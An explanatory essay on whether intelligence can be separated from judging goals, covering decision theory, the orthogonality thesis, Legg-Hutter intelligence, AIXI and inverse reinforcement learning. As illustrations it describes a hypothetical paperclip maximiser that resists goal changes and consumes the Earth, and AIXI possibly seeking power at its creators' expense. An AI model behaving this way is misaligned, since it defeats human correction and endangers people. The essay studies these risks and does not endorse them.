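# Can intelligence be separated from judging which goals are worth pursuing?

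## The question and its terms

In AI research, "intelligence" usually means skill at reaching goals. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether judging if a goal is worth reaching takes the same kind of thinking as working out how to reach it. The answer affects what people should expect of very capable AI systems. The question also arises when a person or an organisation does something well that perhaps nobody should do.

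In December 2024 the consulting firm McKinsey & Company agreed to pay $650 million to end a criminal and civil investigation into its work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. According to the Justice Department's *McKinsey Will Pay $650 Million, Cease Work Relating to Controlled Substances* (2024), McKinsey advised Purdue in 2013 on how to "turbocharge" sales of the drug. McKinsey also agreed not to contest the facts behind the charges. According to Good Morning America's *McKinsey to pay $650 million over role in OxyContin epidemic*, those facts included that the firm "knew the risks and dangers associated with OxyContin" and that its strategy involved identifying which existing prescribers would write the most extra prescriptions if Purdue called on them. "It was a strategy, it was executed and it worked," the US attorney Christopher Kavanaugh said in WBHM's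 *McKinsey & Company to pay $650 million for role in opioid crisis*, adding that it led to unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions.

How well the consultants pursued higher sales is a different question from whether anyone should have pursued higher sales of that drug by those means. On Kavanaugh's account, they did it very well. Calling the plan stupid because it ended in a criminal case and a huge bill does not merge the two questions, since this faults the plan only as a route to McKinsey's own long-run profit. If nobody had investigated, that objection would no longer apply, but the patients would be no better off.

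### Goals and utilities

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls instrumental goals stepping stones. Visits to prescribers were meant to increase prescriptions, and prescriptions to increase revenue, which presumably served the owners' wealth or some further goal. A critic can challenge an instrumental goal by arguing that it won't help to reach the next one, for instance that the visits won't raise sales. This argument doesn't work against a final goal, because there is no next goal, which is why the dispute is mostly about final goals.

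Decision theorists, who study how to choose when the results are uncertain, write an agent's goals down as a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is then an average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each outcome:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

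The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk, with a 60% chance of rain. One walker might assign 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so this walker should take it. A second walker who assigns 4, 2 and 8 has the same order of preference, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the second walker should leave it.

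Both walkers have the same forecast and calculate correctly, yet they act differently, and the calculation doesn't show either of them whether they mind the rain too much. *Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate. The desires don't have to be selfish, since a utility function can rank a gift to charity above a lavish dinner.

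Most decision theorists today read utility as a measure of what the agent prefers, but the philosopher John Broome reads it as a measure of which outcomes are objectively better. The arithmetic is the same either way. On Broome's reading, an agent that maximises expected utility is aiming at the good by definition, but someone has already judged which outcomes are better in assigning the utilities.

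### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" also has two meanings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", applied to whatever goals an agent has. This is instrumental intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) contrast it with general intelligence, the whole range of human-like cognitive abilities, including the ability to reflect on goals.

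Chess programs illustrate the narrow notion of intelligence. They differ greatly in strength while all pursuing the same goal, and none of that strength comes from judging whether chess is worth playing. Müller and Cannon point out that a person who grew up with the sole aim of counting grains of sand could step back from that aim and drop it. Stepping back in this way is goal evaluation, which means judging which final goals are worth pursuing, for whom, and at what sacrifice.

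So on these definitions, goal evaluation is part of general intelligence but not of instrumental intelligence. Häggström doubts that the distinction is so clear. He writes that he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he suspects that an agent reflecting on its goals will judge them by the goals it already has.

### The paperclip maximiser and three senses of "separable"

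The standard example in this literature is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it as a possible superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it would convert first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It has no malice towards anyone. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that it would improve its own intelligence only because a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips. Nobody offers the example as a forecast. According to the same article, paperclips were chosen because hardly anyone would build such a machine and because the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

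Bostrom's definition of superintelligence lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which such a mind excels. By that definition, a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips must still be wise in some sense. Readers who disagree about whether this is coherent are often answering different questions, because "can intelligence be separated from goal evaluation?" has at least three meanings.

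Intelligence is *separable in concept* from goal evaluation if one can define it without saying which goals are good. Instrumental intelligence clearly meets this test, since an engineer could rate the paperclip maximiser's planning without judging whether paperclips are worth making. This does not show that a system could have intelligence without the ability to evaluate goals. A biologist can define a heart without mentioning kidneys, but it does not follow that an animal could live with a heart and no kidneys.

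Intelligence and judging which goals are worth pursuing are *separable in possibility* if an agent could exist with almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal. Bostrom claims that they are, and calls this the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for general intelligence. They argue that an agent with all the human abilities and more could ask whether paperclips are worth the effort, and they see no good reason to assume that it would never ask, or would ask and carry on anyway. Bostrom's critics can therefore accept his definition of intelligence and still deny that a paperclip maximiser with the full range of human abilities could exist.

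Intelligence and judgment about goals are *separable in practice* if real methods of making minds can produce different pairings of intelligence and goals about equally easily. Showing that a pairing is possible is little evidence that it is easy to produce. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it might be hard to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who knew how to build the superintelligence itself. He also thought a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. If so, the two are separable in principle but not equally in practice, since a superintelligence that only makes paperclips would be easier to build than one that shares human values.

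*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that truly intelligent agents have to be flexible and opportunistic, and that it is a mistake to picture a mind organised around one overriding goal. Its example is large language models, which developers train on texts that express many different human goals and values. The models' answers vary with the prompt, sometimes enough to imply inconsistent values. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) reaches a compatible view by treating an AI system as an artefact whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment. On this view, the ends imposed at different levels can conflict, and no single goal is written into the system's code.

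This seems a fair description of the systems people now use, and it makes current methods seem unlikely to produce a literal paperclip maximiser, though it does not show that one is impossible. It is also less comforting than it may sound, since a great diversity of human values includes many bad ones.

If a particular pairing of intelligence and goal is impossible, no method will ever produce it, so showing that it is impossible would also settle the practical question. Showing that the concept of intelligence excludes the pairing would settle much less. Anyone can define "intelligence" to include caring about the right things, and the paperclip maximiser would then not count as intelligent, but it could still do everything it could do before. Bostrom defends his narrow definition on roughly this ground. He wants to predict what a system would do, and a system can fail demanding standards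 of rationality or morality and still be very powerful.

### Which goals, for whom, and at what cost

Goal evaluation is itself three judgements, and an agent can get one right and another wrong.

The most obvious question about goals is which ones to pursue. Relieving pain and selling as many pills as possible are different final goals, though the same actions may serve both for a while.

Evaluating a goal includes judging whom it should serve. Curing every disease is an excellent goal, but an AI system that pursued it would still have gone wrong if it cured only its owners. In the same 2003 paper as the paperclip example, Bostrom warned that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only a small group, such as its own creators. He argued that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. The mathematics of utility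 doesn't settle how much each person should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if utilities measure each person's own preferences, there is no clear way to compare them between people. A 10 on Alice's scale need not equal a 10 on Bob's. Somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets, and that decision is part of evaluating the goal.

The remaining judgement concerns harm to wider systems, the shared arrangements people depend on whether or not they deal with the agent. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the big tobacco companies had spent fifty years deceiving the public about smoking. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes a passage in which she credited them with "enormous skill and sophistication" and condemned their "single-minded focus on their financial success". Smokers suffered most, but Kessler also described "a profound burden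 on our national health care system", as California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported, and found that the companies had suppressed research. People who never smoked therefore helped pay for the hospitals, and the public was deprived of knowledge. A firm could consider the interests of every one of its customers and still ignore harms like these.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

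Two old traditions disagree about whether reason can judge goals at all. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. He thinks it deserves praise when the goal is noble, but calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. A clever bad man may calculate correctly and get exactly what he wanted, but what he gets is a great evil. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true grasp of what is good for human beings. Aristotle holds that nobody can have it without being good, because wickedness distorts a person's view of which goals are worth pursuing. It also takes experience. He observes that the young can become excellent mathematicians, but people doubt that a young man can have practical wisdom.

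Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer, called reason "wholly instrumental" in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), a phrase that Smus singles out as critical in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*. It means that reason can help us reach a goal but cannot determine which goal we should pursue. In a passage that Spender (2024) quotes in *Simon and Knight*, Simon argues that reason can operate only once it has a set of "should's" (values to achieve) and a set of "is's" (facts about the world). Justifying a "should" by logic requires another "should" as a premise, and so on without end. Spender traces the idea to an undergraduate paper on how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce funds, in which Simon saw that value choices determined what the facts meant. The view has older roots, including in the work of David Hume.

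Aristotle and Simon would agree up to a point about the OxyContin consultants. Both could say that the planning was skilful and the aim bad. Aristotle would add that the planners lacked an excellence of mind, whereas Simon might find no fault in their reasoning, only in the values they reasoned from. But Aristotle also says that virtue makes us aim at the right mark, and virtue comes from character and upbringing as well as thought. He therefore does not support the view that enough intellect produces good aims, and on his account more cleverness just makes a bad man more effective.

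That last possibility worries people about AI. If capability brought good goals with it, making an AI system more capable would also make it safer. Müller and Cannon offer a hopeful case in which an ethical superintelligence would pose no existential risk, meaning no threat to the survival of the human species, unless ending the species was the ethical thing to do. If capability doesn't bring good goals, each gain in ability makes a system better at whatever it was already trying to do. Bostrom thought in 2003 that both views might be partly right. A superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but its designers would still have to supply its original motivations. Such a machine could give superb moral advice while still pursuing an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips.

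## Defining intelligence without judging the goal

Instrumental intelligence is easy to describe in words, but the description can hide a judgement about which goals count. That is harder to do in an equation, because someone has to write down every term. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter made the best-known attempt at such an equation in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, reduced them to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of that phrase into mathematics.

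### The Legg-Hutter measure

The result is a sum:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score of the agent π. An agent here is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter don't restrict how it works internally, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. It sends the agent observations, each with a number called the reward, and the agent responds to each with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps both coins, so the reward is a dollar or nothing. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided that the total reward can never exceed 1.

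V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. In a game of guessing how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, always guessing one wins half the rounds and always guessing two wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, one head may be a bad guess, and a better agent will notice this after a while and switch.

The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), sets how much each environment counts. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the weight. Weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k²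 − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average under this weighting.

Suppose there were only three environments, which took 3, 5 and 10 bits to describe. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score 1/1024, or about 0.001. A generalist that earned 0.5 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score about 0.078, eighty times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly but could do nothing else.

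The formula has no separate term for the goal. Legg and Hutter write that the goal is "implicitly defined by the environment", since the environment determines when the agent gets a reward. If the coin game instead paid a dollar for each wrong guess, it would be another computable environment, and agents would get credit for doing well in it too. The sum would also include both a simulated drug market that rewarded an agent for every extra prescription and one that rewarded it for every patient relieved of pain. Their weights would differ only if one program were shorter than the other.

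The score, however, depends on both skill and willingness to pursue goals that someone else has set. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the lowest possible score belongs to an agent that plans perfectly to get as little reward as it can. That agent would have to predict the results of its actions as well as the top scorer does. A paperclip maximiser that ignored the reward signal could also score badly, however good it was at making paperclips. School exams have the same weakness, since a student who knows every answer but wants to fail can get the same zero as one who knows nothing.

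Legg and Hutter concede that nothing in the universe itself defines a reward for a particular agent. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. They made this system part of the environment for convenience. Giving the agent full control of its rewards would make the framework meaningless, because a perfect agent could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

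### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter defined the best-scoring agent, AIXI, before he and Legg defined the score. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem AI researchers are trying to solve. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, with more weight on the simpler ones. After each observation and reward, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. To choose an action, it works through all the ways the future might unfold, averages the expected reward over its hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest average. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because actions that yield useful information tend to have high expected reward while it is still uncertain.

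Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a given length and running time, but its computation time doubles with each additional bit of permitted length. Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and uses the Legg-Hutter score to explain the term "superintelligence".

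AIXI pursues whatever it is rewarded for. Hutter explains that humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". So the people who give the rewards evaluate the goals, rather than AIXI, and if they rewarded cruelty, AIXI would become as good at cruelty as any agent could be.

An external reward is still a particular kind of goal, and a risky one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever they chose to reward. They therefore extend the theory to agents that maximise any continuous utility function over the whole history of actions and observations, where "continuous" means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference. They prove that an optimal way of acting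 exists for every such function. The designer can therefore choose any of these functions as the goal without changing how the agent predicts and plans. In concept, this cleanly separates intelligence from the choice of goal, but it relies on unlimited computing power, which no real designer has.

### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the programming language. A task that takes one line in a language with a built-in command for it may take pages in another. In the theory, the language corresponds to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. K is the length of the shortest program for that machine.

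For some purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. AIXI predicts using a method that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff devised. If the task is only to predict a sequence, switching machines therefore changes the limit on the method's number of errors by a constant.

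Leike and Hutter showed that intelligence scores can depend heavily on how environments are weighted. For any version of AIXI, there is an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The rules allow this environment to have 99.9% of the total weight, as long as every other computable environment keeps some weight above zero. AIXI then scores at most 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a similar choice of weights, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

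Certain starting beliefs can also make AIXI perform badly, even without any change to how it is scored. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs that makes AIXI nearly certain it will never get reward again if it departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine brings reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never finds out that the belief is false. If the task is to predict a string of ones and zeros and the routine gets one in three right, AIXI will also get one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

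Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". This is a considerable retreat for Hutter, who in 2003 had called AIXI parameter-free and saw strong arguments that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He and Legg had admitted in 2007 that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

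One can object that these weights are rigged and that nobody would choose them in good faith. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural one. Markus Müller's 2010 attempt failed on mathematical grounds. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, since someone still has to choose the standard machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls intrinsically desirable properties of such machines "elusive" and proposes symmetry as a candidate. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) says that a suitable class of machines must not allow arbitrary weights, which it describes as a partial answer.

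According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding a good method of exploration reduces AIXI's dogmatism. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But this changes the agent and leaves the weights in the score as arbitrary as before. Exploring enough can also require the agent to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

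Practical tests require the same choice on a smaller scale. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at translation, while another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first system wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If translation counts for 70% of the total, the second wins by 0.61 to 0.48. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a different measure, accepts that intelligence is always relative to some domain. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link that Legg and Hutter draw between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, without which it is unclear why simple environments should count for more.

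The choice of machine doesn't reintroduce goal evaluation in the sense that matters here. The weights express a view about which abilities matter to the measurement, which is different from a view about which goals are worth pursuing. An examiner of locksmiths, for example, has to decide how much opening a safe should count, and can give it a great deal of weight without approving of burglary.

The measure favours some kinds of goals over others. The rule for handing out rewards is part of the environment's program, so, other things being equal, a goal that takes 20 more bits to state gets about a millionth of the weight. Skill at counting grains of sand is likely to get far more weight than skill at serving any one detailed account of human welfare. Genewein and colleagues mention giving more weight to tasks "of current and future human interest". That would make the measure more useful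 to people, but someone would then have to decide what interests people, and choosing tests would become much harder to separate from evaluating goals.

### Can a goal be read off from behaviour?

With AIXI, the designer specifies the goal and the mathematics determines the behaviour. People usually face the reverse problem of working out from someone's behaviour what that person wants and how competently they are pursuing it. AI researchers have tried to automate this with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. If skill and goals were clearly distinct ingredients of behaviour, enough observation might separate them.

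Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can't separate what a person wants from how rationally they pursue it. They describe a person with a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π, and has to find a planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

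Their first theorem holds that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, whether the function rewards paperclips or penalises them. An observer therefore cannot use behaviour to rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

The umbrella example from the previous section shows how this works. A walker always takes an umbrella when rain is likely, and at least three explanations fit:

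| Planner | Reward for taking the umbrella | Reward for leaving it | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes it |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes it |
| Indifferent: takes it regardless | 0 | 0 | Takes it |

The first walker wants to stay dry and acts sensibly. The second wants to get soaked but always does the opposite of what would achieve that. The third has no preference and carries the umbrella as a reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any policy, however complicated, can be explained in the same three ways. If the reward is defined as 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, the agent counts as perfectly rational. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward gives the anti-rational version.

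More data won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity is also worse than the ones researchers knew about before. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change what is best, so an observer doesn't need to detect it. But mistaking a reward function for its opposite matters a lot. A helpful robot that settled on the second explanation would hide the umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to quantify the danger. Whatever an agent does when it has no idea which reward function is right, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

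### Why simplicity does not help

Occam's razor does not justify dismissing the anti-rational walker, though most people would find it far-fetched. The natural way to apply the razor here is again to prefer the planner and reward with the shortest joint description. Its failure is surprising because a preference for simplicity often makes learning possible despite results of this kind.

If a planner and reward fit the policy, running the planner on the reward reproduces it, so their joint description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The indifferent explanation consists of little more than the policy, with a short instruction to follow it and a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The explanation that the agent wants exactly what it does is about as simple too.

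Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the reversed one either. Suppose an observer has found a sensible account of someone's goals and biases. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so an account in which the person wants the exact opposite is almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible account is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would need to specify each human bias in detail. One well-known experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference and many others like it. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they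 hear an argument. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence but don't prove. If it is right, a strict preference for simplicity would lead an observer away from the truth.

The argument has one gap, the same one Leike and Hutter found. How simple an account is depends on the language it is written in, and one could invent a language in which the true account of a person's goals is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like flipping a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, because anyone who picked a language to make the true account shortest would need to already know that account.

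Yet people read each other's goals all the time and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be the case from what is the case without further assumptions. Herbert Simon's reasoner needed a supply of "should's" before it could start reasoning, and an observer needs something similar to work out somebody else's "should's".

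Researchers can make progress by making an assumption about the planner, though ambiguity remains. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a known utility function and measures how well it predicts an agent's behaviour, allowing for any level of competence. It assumes that the agent behaves as randomly as its level of competence permits. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of behaviour. Typically, several reward functions still fit. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), they study agents whose impatience follows a more human-like pattern. These agents' behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to determine what would be best for them.

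The theorem is only about behaviour, so an observer might still find the goal by looking inside the agent. In a chess program, the part that scores positions is easy to find, but in other systems it may be much harder to say which part is the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with approaches based on internal mechanism as well as those based on behaviour, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

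### Trading beliefs against utilities

Armstrong and Mindermann's result relies on agents that may be irrational. But the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows that the agent maximises expected utility without error, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and behaviour depends only on the product.

Take an agent that considers two worlds equally likely. An action that has utility U₁ in the first world and U₂ in the second has an expected utility of ½U₁ + ½U₂. Now give the first world double weight, so that the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and halve all utilities in the first world. The new expected utility is

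2/3 × ½U₁ + 1/3 × U₂ = 1/3 × U₁ + 1/3 × U₂ = 2/3 × (½U₁ + ½U₂)

Every action's expected utility is now two-thirds of what it was. The ranking of the actions stays the same, and so does the choice.

Suppose a walker thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 4 whether or not it rains, and going without is worth 2 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 5, so the walker leaves it. A second walker puts the chance of rain at two-thirds but cares half as much about anything that happens when it rains. Taking the umbrella is then worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4, or about 2.7, and leaving it is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 8, or about 3.3. Both walkers leave the umbrella at home, so someone watching them couldn't tell which one thinks rain is more likely.

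Offering them bets on the weather wouldn't help. The second walker thinks a bet on rain is more likely to pay off but values money half as much when it rains, and the two effects cancel out. Showing them both a new forecast wouldn't help either, because each would update correctly and the second would still give rain twice the odds that the first does. The same holds for any number of worlds. If we multiply each world's probability by any positive factor, divide the utilities in that world by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent's choices stay the same, as long as its actions don't affect which world is real.

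An observer can rule this out by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every world, so that a dry coat or a dollar has the same value whatever the weather. That assumption is often sensible, but an umbrella is worth more in the rain, and a fire insurance payout may be worth more to someone whose house has just burned down. Asking the walkers what they believe would also separate them, if they answer honestly. But treating an answer as honest assumes something about how a person's goals and beliefs produce their behaviour, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

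Intelligence can be separated in concept from judging goals, because Legg and Hutter's definition and the extended version of AIXI both leave the goal open. But the person who writes the definition makes this separation. An engineer who gives AIXI a utility function knows which part is the goal. Someone who only watches the finished machine could explain its behaviour by many different combinations of goals, beliefs and competence.

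## The orthogonality thesis and the case for it

Legg and Hutter's equation doesn't specify a goal, but a definition can't show that the agents it describes could exist. Bostrom claimed in 2012 that they could. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph. Each point on the graph represents a possible agent, including a brilliant one that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

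Bostrom thinks this sounds odd because we judge the range of minds by the people we know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical compared with all possible minds. In another example, which Bostrom borrows from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, old science fiction magazine covers occasionally showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably never asked why a giant bug would find a woman attractive. An AI could be stranger still, because evolution would at least have given the alien motives involving food, injury or offspring.

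This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that any clever mind would want sensible things, but it is much weaker evidence that every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. To argue that every pairing is possible, Bostrom relies mainly on the idea that a search for good plans can serve any goal.

His thesis is only about instrumental intelligence and logical possibility, and he also sets some limits on it, none of which rules out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. It might also need some processing power before the goal could affect its decisions, and a goal that never affects an agent's decisions is hardly that agent's goal. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

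### Does the thesis need Hume?

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form certain moral beliefs, and that these beliefs would motivate it to act well. David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails, because the agent could believe that making paperclips is wrong and not care. But Hume's theory is controversial, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

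The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. It would feel some pull towards sparing people and a stronger pull towards paperclips. Alternatively, it might never acquire the motivating beliefs, if high intelligence doesn't require them. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire, so a theory of how human beliefs and desires interact might not apply to it.

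The last of these comes close to assuming the thesis, since Bostrom adds the condition that someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal. The other two are more useful because they make clear that an opponent would have to show both that intelligence brings the moral beliefs with it and that no desire could outweigh them. Bostrom gives a similar answer to moral realists, and to philosophers like Derek Parfit who think some preferences are irrational in themselves. He argues that an agent might lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp these truths and still be superb at planning.

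### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defended a narrower thesis at greater length. He begins by conceding that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient wouldn't stay efficient, and it's hard to see how it could have become efficient. An agent that wanted to impress people who wanted it to be less efficient would have the same problem. Other goals are too complex to use. An agent couldn't function as an intelligent being if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years every time it checked what its goal was.

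Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version of the thesis, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves out less intelligent agents because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. The goal can be unachievable, since an agent could spend its life trying to disprove a basic rule of logic. He claims only that agents with these goals could exist, and makes no claim about whether an agent would keep its goal while becoming more intelligent.

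Armstrong's argument starts with ideal agents. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI would maximise that reward better than any other agent. He also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. Either agent could have almost any goal. But AIXI and the supercomputer are impossible in practice, so he still has to extend the argument to agents that could exist in our world.

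Armstrong uses a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources and some goal, G, must design a limited agent that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. It would find the most effective design that the laws of physics allow. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because if the designer would succeed, the agent it designs is possible.

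Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore believe that for some goal G this designer would fail. They must also believe that a human society would fail to build an efficient machine with goal G, even if it was highly motivated and had a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI. The motive could come from a powerful and truthful being that promised the society great rewards for success and destruction for failure. The being could also promise never to run the machine, which would remove the moral objection to building it. A society that was highly motivated to achieve G directly would have to fail too, and so would any society of aliens. No reward training or evolutionary process could produce an efficient agent with goal G. Armstrong finds all these claims extraordinarily strong.

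### Does the designer prove anything?

The step with the unlimited designer assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Unlimited intelligence guarantees that the designer will find the best possible design, but the best possible design might not be any good. A perfect mathematician couldn't find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. Someone who thinks no efficient agent could have goal G will expect the designer to fail for the same reason. Armstrong himself says the later claims on his list "all derive from the first", which is that no efficient real-world agent with goal G can exist. He includes them to illustrate how strong that claim is.

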